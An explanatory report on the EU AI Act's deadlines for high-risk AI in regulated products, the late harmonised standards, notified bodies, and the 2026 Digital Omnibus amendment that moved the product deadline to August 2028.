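# The EU AI Act's August 2027 deadline for regulated products and older general-purpose AI models

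## Why the AI Act gave regulated products until August 2027

The high-risk rules in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will apply to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally scheduled. Companies that put a general-purpose AI model (such as a large language model) on the EU market before August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

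The deadlines for regulated products and older general-purpose AI models were originally the same day. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved only the product deadline. The reason products had their own deadline depends on how the Act decides which products it covers.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and leaves most systems alone. High-risk systems fall between these two groups, and a company may sell them only if they meet set requirements. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially a product-safety law, which requires the maker of an AI system to make it safe before it reaches the market, much as older EU laws do for toys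 and pressure vessels.

### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws, or Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the first the product safety route. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission gives the examples of an AI component in robot-assisted surgery for Annex I and software that sorts CVs for recruiters for Annex III.

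Annex I is mostly meant to prevent physical harm, and Annex III to protect people's rights. A company whose system appears in Annex III can avoid high-risk status by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and makers of regulated products cannot use it. Whether their AI is high-risk depends on what it does in the product and on how strictly the older product law already treats that product.

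### The test for products

The European Commission's *Article 6* page carries the original test. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if two conditions both hold:

1. The AI system is intended as a safety component of a product that an Annex I law covers, or the AI system is itself such a product.
2. Under that same law, the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale. This means that an outside body, and not just the maker, checks whether the product meets the law. The outside body is normally a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the job.

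The term "safety component" does a lot of work here. In the original definition it covers a part that fulfils a safety function, and also a part whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the difference. A camera system that spots a person inside a robot's work area and stops the robot has a safety function. Software that tunes the flame in a gas boiler does not, since its purpose is to save fuel, but if a fault in it could cause carbon monoxide to form, it is a safety component anyway. Software that learns when a household likes the heating on is neither, because the worst it can do is leave people cold or raise the bill. (The 2026 amendment has since narrowed the definition.)

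Some companies sell hospitals a separate program that looks for tumours in medical scans. EU medical-device law, which is listed in Annex I, treats software with a medical purpose as a device in its own right. The program is therefore itself a regulated product and meets the first condition, whether or not it is a safety component of the scanner.

The second condition depends on the software's risk class. Medical-device law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, and software that informs a diagnosis generally falls in class IIa or above. MDCG (2025), a set of answers that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board jointly endorsed, confirms that every device in classes IIa, IIb and III needs a notified body. The tumour software therefore meets both conditions and is high-risk. Although the device's class determines its status under the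 AI Act, high-risk status under the Act does not move the device into a higher class.

OpenRegulatory, a newsletter on medical software, mentions an official example of class I software, an app that turns selected symbols into spoken language for patients with, say, cerebral palsy. If the maker adds an AI model that predicts the next symbol, and this does not change the app's class, the app is still a medical device and meets the first condition. But it does not meet the second, because the maker of an ordinary class I device may certify it without a notified body, so the app is not high-risk.

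Some product laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, let the maker of certain products skip the notified body only if it has followed harmonised standards, the European technical standards whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats third-party assessment as "required" for these products for the purposes of classification. On this view, the maker may choose its procedure, but the product's high-risk status stays the same. One could argue the opposite from the wording of Article 6(1) alone, since a maker that follows the standards never has to use a notified body. The Commission's best support is the preamble to the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation, which takes the same position for toys.

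### What a high-risk provider has to do

The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For a high-risk system it has to meet Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system, and Article 17, which concerns the company:

- Article 9: the provider runs a risk-management process over the system's whole life, to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
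- Article 10: the data for training, validating and testing the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11: before sale, the provider writes technical documentation that lets authorities and notified bodies judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
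- Article 13: the provider gives the organisations that will use the system clear instructions, including what it can do and where its limits lie.
- Article 14: the design must allow people to supervise the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15: the system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack to a degree that suits its purpose.
- Article 17: the provider keeps a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for everything from testing to regulatory strategy.

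A maker of tumour-detection software already does much of this, because medical-device law also requires risk management, technical documentation and a quality management system. According to MDCG, however, that law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. For example, a detector trained on scans from too narrow a group of patients may miss tumours in other patients, and Article 10 is meant to prevent this kind of failure. The Act's preamble makes the same point about machinery and concludes that the two sets of rules should apply together.

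To reduce duplication, the maker may, under Article 8(2), include the AI Act's tests and paperwork in the files it already keeps for the product law. The maker must still meet every requirement of both laws.

### Section A, Section B and the transport laws

All of that applies only to Section A of Annex I, which originally listed twelve laws, including those on machinery (moved to Section B by the 2026 amendment), toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. These laws follow a common EU template, the New Legislative Framework. Each law sets out what a product must achieve, technical standards supply the detail, and each law uses assessment procedures from a standard set. In the least demanding procedure, module A, the manufacturer checks its own work. Most of the stricter ones require a notified body to assess the design, the production or both.

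The AI Act follows the same template, so the existing assessment can include its requirements. For the tumour software, the check under medical-device law also covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, so there is no separate AI inspection.

Section B originally listed eight transport laws, covering civil aviation, motor vehicles, motorcycles, tractors, ships' equipment and railways. Almost none of the Act applies directly to AI in these products. The exceptions are the classification test, a clause on reviewing the Act, and a group of closing articles. These articles amend the transport laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under them. For example, the Commission's draft guidelines describe a lane-assistance system as a safety component. Its maker has no direct obligations under Articles 9 to 15, but has to watch for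 changes in vehicle law.

The lawmakers gave a reason for this in Recital 49 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. It refers to the technical and regulatory peculiarities of each sector and to the aim of not interfering with its existing governance, assessment procedures and authorities. This makes sense for transport, because public authorities approve new types of car and aircraft under their own long-standing procedures, and a notified body checking the AI separately would interfere with them.

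Section B never had a deadline for the substantive requirements. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union says only that the transport laws will take up equivalent requirements "in due course". So while the August 2027 date still applied to products, it mattered in practice for those in Section A. For a carmaker, it would have done little more than establish that a lane-assistance system was high-risk.

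### The original calendar

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The original Article 113, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set out four steps for applying it.

| Date | Months after entry into force | What started to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | 6 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | 12 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
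| 2 August 2026 | 24 | Everything else, including the high-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2027 | 36 | Article 6(1) and the obligations that follow from it |

Article 113 delayed Articles 9 to 15 for products indirectly, by postponing Article 6(1), the rule that makes a product's AI high-risk. Until that rule applied, no AI system counted as high-risk through Annex I, so the requirements did not apply on that basis.

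*The AI Act*, a guide to the law's deadlines (Zenner, 2024), traces the date for older general-purpose models to a separate provision, Article 111, which covers systems and models already on the market. New models had to comply from August 2025, and older ones got two more years. As far as the text shows, it was a coincidence that this extension ended on the same day as the product deadline, and it was later easy enough to move one date without the other.

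Article 111 also contained an exemption that fitted badly with the product date. High-risk systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 had to comply only if their design changed significantly afterwards. The rules for Annex III systems started on that day, but those for regulated products started a year later. A medical device first sold in March 2027 would therefore have missed the exemption even though its requirements did not yet apply, and the Act's timetable did not make clear what its maker should do that August.

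### Where the third year came from

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had one general start date for both kinds of high-risk system, 24 months after entry into force, with no extra year for products.

The national governments, acting through the Council of the EU, adopted their version of the Act on 6 December 2022. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) described it as broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's text. It also had a longer transition period, and Inside Privacy's *EU AI Policy and Regulation* (2023) said to expect the obligations three years after entry into force. The third year applied to everyone, not specifically to product makers.

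Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the two sides reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The resulting law sets a general deadline of two years, with three years for products covered by Annex I. It looks like a compromise in which the governments kept their third year for products and gave it up for hiring, credit and policing, but this is a guess from the outcome because the decisive talks were private.

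The Act does not explain why regulated products were given 36 months, although its preamble gives reasons for some of the earlier dates. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 179* reproduces the passage. The bans came early because lawmakers considered the risks unacceptable and wanted the bans to have an effect in other proceedings, such as civil cases. The rules on notified bodies and governance came a year before the general date so that the supervisory system would be operating in time.

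The nearest thing to an official explanation came two years after the Act, in 2026, when the European Union postponed the high-risk rules and again gave products a later date than the uses listed in Annex III. It said that this gap was consistent with the original one and was meant to give "the necessary time for adaptation and implementation of the corresponding obligations". This is a weak explanation, because makers of Annex III systems, such as hiring software, also have to adapt.

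The lawmakers could have made a better argument for giving products more time. A maker of medical devices has to satisfy two laws in a single assessment, and it often depends on a notified body that must first show it is competent to judge AI. The rules for designating such bodies under the AI Act only started to apply in August 2025, a year before the general date. But the same maker already has a quality management system, a risk file and a working relationship with its assessor, while many providers under Annex III start from nothing. The case for giving products longer is therefore plausible but not obvious, and the lawmakers should have explained it.

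## Why the technical standards came late, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act's accuracy requirement, Article 15, gives no figure or test, and the other requirements for high-risk systems are about as general. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and the Commission requested them in May 2023. By late October 2026 only one had legal effect. It covers how a company organises itself and doesn't specify how accurate a system such as a tumour detector must be.

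### How a standard gets its legal effect

EU product law has relied on standards in this way since 1985. The European Commission described its part in the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The full sequence runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more European standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies.
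2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021, and the national bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do no drafting.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the text as a European standard, with the prefix EN.
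5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and against its own request. If satisfied, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal.

Until the last step, the standard is a private document that a company can buy and follow, but following it has no special legal effect. Afterwards, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard on logging, for example, gives no presumption about human oversight. Providers may also prove compliance without the standards, but this usually means a longer argument with the assessor.

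The Commission checks, among other things, whether a standard's wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that the Commission must monitor standards work in detail. After publication, Parliament or a national government can still object formally, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference to the standard.

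### What a missing standard costs a product maker

A company that sells CV-sorting software can assess its own system under the AI Act, without hiring an outside assessor, even if no standard exists. The same is true for nearly all Annex III systems, with an exception for biometrics. Without standards, the assessment is harder and the company is less sure of the result.

Makers of regulated products can be worse off. Some product laws let them skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. But if the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the maker has also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may write itself under Article 41 when standards are missing or inadequate.

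Suppose a company makes a toy robot with AI software that limits the force of its grip, so that it cannot crush a child's finger. The company follows every relevant toy standard. If the toy had no AI, the company could certify the toy itself. With the AI, and with no AI standards to follow, it has to pay a notified body. It would still need the notified body if the standards covered everything except logging.

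The 2026 amendment kept the self-certification option open. In its preamble, the European Union confirms that high-risk AI in a product does not automatically bring in a notified body, and that makers can still rely on standards where the product law allows it. This is little comfort while most of the standards are missing. (Tumour-detection software needs a notified body in any case, so its maker loses certainty but no choice of procedure.)

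The Commission could have solved the toy maker's problem with common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it had no plan to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also raised the possibility of issuing guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance might well help a company work out what Article 10 requires of its training data. But under Article 43(3), only standards and common specifications can remove the need for a notified body, so a toy maker that followed the guidance would still need one.

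### Two missed deadlines

The Commission issued its first request for standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, according to the letter opening the European Ombudsman's inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The deadline was April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal when the request was issued, and its final text appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024. JTC 21 then had about nine months to match its drafts to that text.

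In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, which still had basic problems. The European Commission reports that the main problems concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, looked like a possible shortcut for Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. The Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals, so a company could manage risk very well in this sense while mainly protecting its revenue. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

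Another factor was JTC 21's reliance on consensus among national delegations. In a presentation included in a 2025 Council of the EU paper, the committee asked national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. This suggests that some comments had met neither standard, though the committee did not say so directly.

In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, M/613, which refers to the final Act. According to the European Parliament, the new deadline was August 2025. It is hard to see how JTC 21 could have finished in two months what it had not finished in two years, and it missed that date too. (Lawmakers later cited the delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.)

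CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A new drafting group would help consolidate the drafts, and the working groups would see each draft for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately.

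Under this approach, a reviewer could point out during the enquiry that a test for bias misses an important group of people, and the test could still go into the published standard. If the Commission then published a reference to that standard, companies using the flawed test would have the presumption of conformity until a new version replaced it. A separate drafting group may also take influence away from the working groups, where consumer organisations and trade unions have their experts.

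CEN and CENELEC answer that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission's own review is probably the more important safeguard. The shortcut seems defensible as long as the Commission is willing to reject a bad standard, but rejecting one gets harder when it is already more than a year late. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again stressed the urgency of the work at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November.

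On 7 October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to the standards system as a whole to make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### EN 18286, the first to finish

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to complete the whole procedure. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is dated October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and published it in July. The Commission completed the procedure on 14 October 2026 by publishing the reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

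EN 18286 mainly covers the requirements of Article 17. It gives companies in any sector a framework for governing an AI system's development, controlling the system throughout its life and documenting the work. CEN and CENELEC say it also covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires companies to have procedures for such matters, but a procedure for testing accuracy is different from a standard that specifies how to measure it.

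EN 18286 changes little for the maker of the toy robot, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything". The standard deals with Article 17, which is not among the requirements that standards must cover before a maker can skip the notified body. The company could therefore follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have to pay for an outside assessment.

All the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the drafts below, among others. The prefix prEN marks a draft European standard, and the last column matches each draft to the Act by subject.

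| Draft | Subject | Related article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 would get there around December 2027, which is after the original product deadline and eight months before the new one. Some drafts may be further along, and others may need more time, since a test for bias is probably harder to agree on than a set of company procedures.

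Product makers may have to wait for another layer of standards. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union says that the Commission should request documents that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws, so that a company does not test and document the same thing twice. It wants these documents "without undue delay", but they should build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, nearly all of which are unfinished.

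### The complaint about secrecy

In July 2025, before CEN and CENELEC adopted their shortcuts, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission was handling the standards. It argued that private bodies were writing rules with legal effect, that large technology companies had too much influence, and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

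The European Commission replied that it could not publish the experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission also argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling in favour of public access to harmonised standards does not extend to preparatory papers such as minutes and drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference is in the Official Journal. It added that releasing these papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

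On industry influence, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted to know. The Commission also argued, more convincingly, that drafting these standards takes technical expertise, much of which is in companies.

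The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission's arguments date from February, so they do not address her suggestions, which an Ombudsman has no power to impose.

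### The supply of notified bodies

The shortage of standards means more makers need a notified body, because they cannot self-certify. Notified bodies have also been slow to become available. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to both the late standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks.

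The amendment simplifies the paperwork for these bodies. Where a product law provides for it, a body can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. A body that already works under several product laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment, has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act.

For 18 months from 27 July 2026, until around 28 January 2028, bodies already designated under a Section A law may also assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, subject to certain conditions. According to the preamble, these bodies may apply for designation under the AI Act during that period or afterwards.

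Waiting would be risky, though, because the high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028, about six months after the temporary power ends. A body that applied late could be allowed to assess AI in 2027, before any product maker had to comply, but lose that permission by August 2028, when its customers needed it.

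## How the Digital Omnibus moved the product deadline to August 2028

In November 2025, with every standard for high-risk AI still unfinished, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until companies had the help they needed to comply. Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but replaced the condition with fixed dates. They also took machinery out of the rules that apply directly and narrowed the definition of a safety component, neither of which the Commission had proposed.

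### A start date that depended on the Commission

Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal of 19 November 2025, the start date would have worked like this:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available.
2. The rules start six months after that decision for Annex III uses, such as hiring software, and 12 months after it for AI in products.
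3. If there is no decision, or it comes too late, the rules start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products.

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 February 2027, hiring software would have had to comply from 1 August 2027 and tumour-detection software from 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 August 2027 would not have changed the deadline for products, because the 12 months would have ended after the latest date.

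This idea is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to follow a rule before it can find out how. But the European Commission did not define "adequate". The proposal's preamble mentions harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines as measures that might count, but does not require all of them. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the deadline with guidelines alone, even though guidelines would not have let a toy maker skip the notified body. It would also have been judging work it was partly responsible for, since it requests the standards and writes the guidelines.

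The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, though it published a staff paper on costs and savings. It called the amendments technical and argued that no policy options "could meaningfully be tested and compared". This argument is hard to accept, because a fixed date was an alternative to the Commission's conditional one, and the Council was working on a text with a fixed date less than four months later.

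### Why the lawmakers chose fixed dates

The member state chairing the Council of the European Union removed the mechanism and kept only the Commission's latest dates in a compromise draft of 5 March 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These dates remained after the negotiations with Parliament.

| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
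| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty, and fixed dates do that better than the Commission's plan would have. Under that plan, a lift manufacturer designing a model for early 2028 could not have known whether the model would have to comply at launch. Notified bodies would also have had trouble deciding when to hire AI specialists.

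The lawmakers were probably right to fix the dates. Fixed dates could arrive before the standards are ready, but the Commission's plan had the same risk because its latest dates were identical. The lawmakers gave up only the chance of an earlier start. For products, an earlier start would have required the Commission to declare the compliance support ready before August 2027, which looks unlikely given how few standards were finished by late 2026.

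The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not provide for the standards being late again. In the preamble, lawmakers ask the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time" and mention the aim of avoiding further delays, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is. If most standards are still missing in early 2028, companies will have a precedent for requesting more time.

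The amendment postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the product rules by 12, so product makers now have eight months longer to comply than makers of hiring software, down from a year.

### From the proposal to the Official Journal

The negotiators had little time, because the Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. They reached agreement on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's information note of that day, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

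Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Without it, the rules for hiring and credit software would have started on that deadline with no AI Act standards in the Official Journal.

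The two sides also had to decide how to handle overlap between the AI Act and the product laws. In its March draft, the Council's presidency wanted to address it through guidance. It argued that the AI Act complements the product laws by adding rules on risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. In its view, makers mainly needed the Commission to explain how to handle both sets of rules in one risk-management and quality system.

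Parts of the machinery industry wanted more than guidance. They lobbied for simpler compliance in the name of European competitiveness, as Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report from the European Trade Union Confederation. In the final law, machinery is the only one of the twelve original Section A laws to move to Section B. (For the other eleven, the Commission received a power to limit duties that overlap.)

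### The machinery settlement

Forklifts, industrial robots and many other machines fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023. Now that this law is in Section B, the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission has to add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament or the Council can block.

The new rules must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and four other articles:

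- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping the system's logs
- Article 72, on monitoring the system after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the rules must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as for other products. The transport laws in Section B have no such deadline.

Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission has to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers might then not learn until that summer that neither had objected. Ståhl and Romani report that the Commission has started work on the amendment.

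If the Commission is late, or if Parliament blocks the rules, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery. A lift maker must comply on 2 August 2028 whether or not the standards are ready, but a forklift maker must meet the new AI requirements only if the Commission has written them. Lawmakers could have avoided this weakness by keeping machinery in Section A until the new rules applied.

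The law also lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards and common specifications until the Machinery Regulation has its own for high-risk AI. A machine that follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI. This currently offers very little, because the Commission has not yet added those requirements and nearly all of the AI Act standards are unfinished.

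### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer cannot certify such a component alone, even by following every available standard.

The Regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. They must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show this data to authorities for a year after collection. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

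Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. This is fair on training data and bias, since the Regulation has nothing like the Act's Article 10. But it leaves the impression that a manufacturer could sell a self-learning safety system with no rules written for it, when such rules will apply from January 2027.

### The forklift that fails to brake

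Ståhl and Romani describe a warehouse forklift whose AI detects imminent collisions and triggers the emergency brake. When a worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to stop the truck just in time. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI itself, because there is no record.

Under the original AI Act, the maker of such a forklift would have had to meet Articles 9 to 15 from August 2027 if the Machinery Regulation required a notified body to assess the brake. Article 10 would have required training data representative of the warehouse, presumably including people half hidden by boxes. Article 12 would have required logs, and Article 15 would have required the system to recognise people accurately enough for its purpose.

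Under the amendment, the protection takes effect in two stages. From January 2027, a new forklift with a self-learning brake needs an outside assessment and has to record its safety decisions. This would partly supply the missing record, although the Machinery Regulation provides it for the authorities and gives the driver or a safety representative no right to see it. The requirements on training data should follow by August 2028.

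Many AI systems learn during development and then stay fixed once they are on sale. A manufacturer could argue that such a system is not "self-evolving", so the brake does not need a notified body. If that is right, the brake also fails the second condition in Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which requires a third-party assessment, and is not high-risk. The new delegated acts would then not cover it, since they concern only high-risk systems. This problem is older than the amendment, but it may matter more to warehouse workers than the move to Section B.

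### A narrower definition of safety component

The amendment keeps both tests in the original definition, safety function and dangerous failure, but defines "safety function". A component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. In the preamble, the European Union explains that the old wording risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified.

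Article 6 has three new paragraphs:

- Article 6(1a): an AI system is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b): it is a safety component anyway if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c): a product does not meet the third-party assessment condition if it needs that assessment solely because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals.

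The forklift's brake remains a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. Marketing it as driver assistance would not change that, since Article 6(1a) covers only assistance unrelated to safety.

Software that picks the quickest route between the shelves is meant to improve efficiency, so it does not fulfil a safety function. If it only suggests a route to the driver, a bad suggestion wastes time, and the software is not a safety component. If it steers the truck itself, a fault could send the truck into a worker, so the software is a safety component under Article 6(1b).

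The new paragraphs are less clear about property. Suppose the route software runs only in a warehouse with no people in it, where a fault could topple a rack of goods. The general definition still includes failures that endanger property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. The software therefore seems to fall under the exclusion in Article 6(1a), although a court might disagree.

Article 6(1c) makes no difference to the forklift, because any outside assessment of its brake would be about safety. It matters more for wireless products, whose AI no longer becomes high-risk solely because their use of the radio spectrum requires assessment by a notified body. This is a sensible correction, since the risk of radio interference is unrelated to whether the AI could hurt someone.

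Ståhl and Romani warn that any further narrowing could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. Under the current wording, it remains high-risk. But the provider decides a system's intended purpose, so Article 6(1b) is an important safeguard against descriptions chosen to avoid that category. If lawmakers removed it, the unions' warning would be much more serious.

### Duplicated rules or a gap for workers

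The argument for moving machinery is that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws about the same hazard. A forklift maker, for example, already assesses collision risk under machinery law. Under the original plan, it would have assessed the AI's part in that risk again under the AI Act, which has different terms and standards. The European Union accepted that the two laws might overlap and cited the "specific nature of machinery" as a reason for treating the sector separately.

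Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, such as the shared product file under Article 8(2). The lawmakers seem to agree in part, since they write elsewhere in the same preamble that the AI Act complements the Annex I product laws "without duplicating them". They don't explain why this is true of lifts and pressure equipment but not of machinery. Still, a shared file does not remove the work of reconciling two legal texts, and a single set of rules written for machines could be easier to follow.

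The unions argue that workers have lost clear legal safeguards in exchange for rules that do not exist yet. Ståhl and Romani especially object to leaving the matter unresolved until August 2028. They accept that the borrowed standards provide some continuity, but point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

Part of this complaint is about the general delay. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would not have applied to forklifts before 2 August 2028. Moving machinery out of Section A therefore removes no protection that workers would otherwise have had before that date.

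The unions have a stronger case about what happens afterwards. The Commission only has to carry over the "relevant" requirements, which leaves it some room to choose. The list of articles also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Machinery Regulation mainly applies to companies that make and sell machines, so it has no obvious place for a duty on employers. National labour law may fill the gap in some countries.

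How much the industry gains depends on the same choices. If the Commission carries over every requirement in full, manufacturers will save some paperwork but do most of the same work. Large savings would probably mean weakening the requirements, which lawmakers have ruled out.

### Whether products needed another year

By the summer of 2026, lawmakers had little alternative to delaying the rules for Annex III uses. The deadline for products was still a year away, so lawmakers could have postponed the Annex III rules first and taken longer to decide on products, including the question of machinery.

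But another year of discussion would probably not have saved the August 2027 date, because the standards and the designation of notified bodies were both running late. Manufacturers would have had to pay for assessments against requirements that neither they nor their assessors could interpret with confidence. Existing product law continues to apply during the delay, so a tumour detector still needs approval as a medical device.

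The best argument against the delay is that some of its effects are permanent. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

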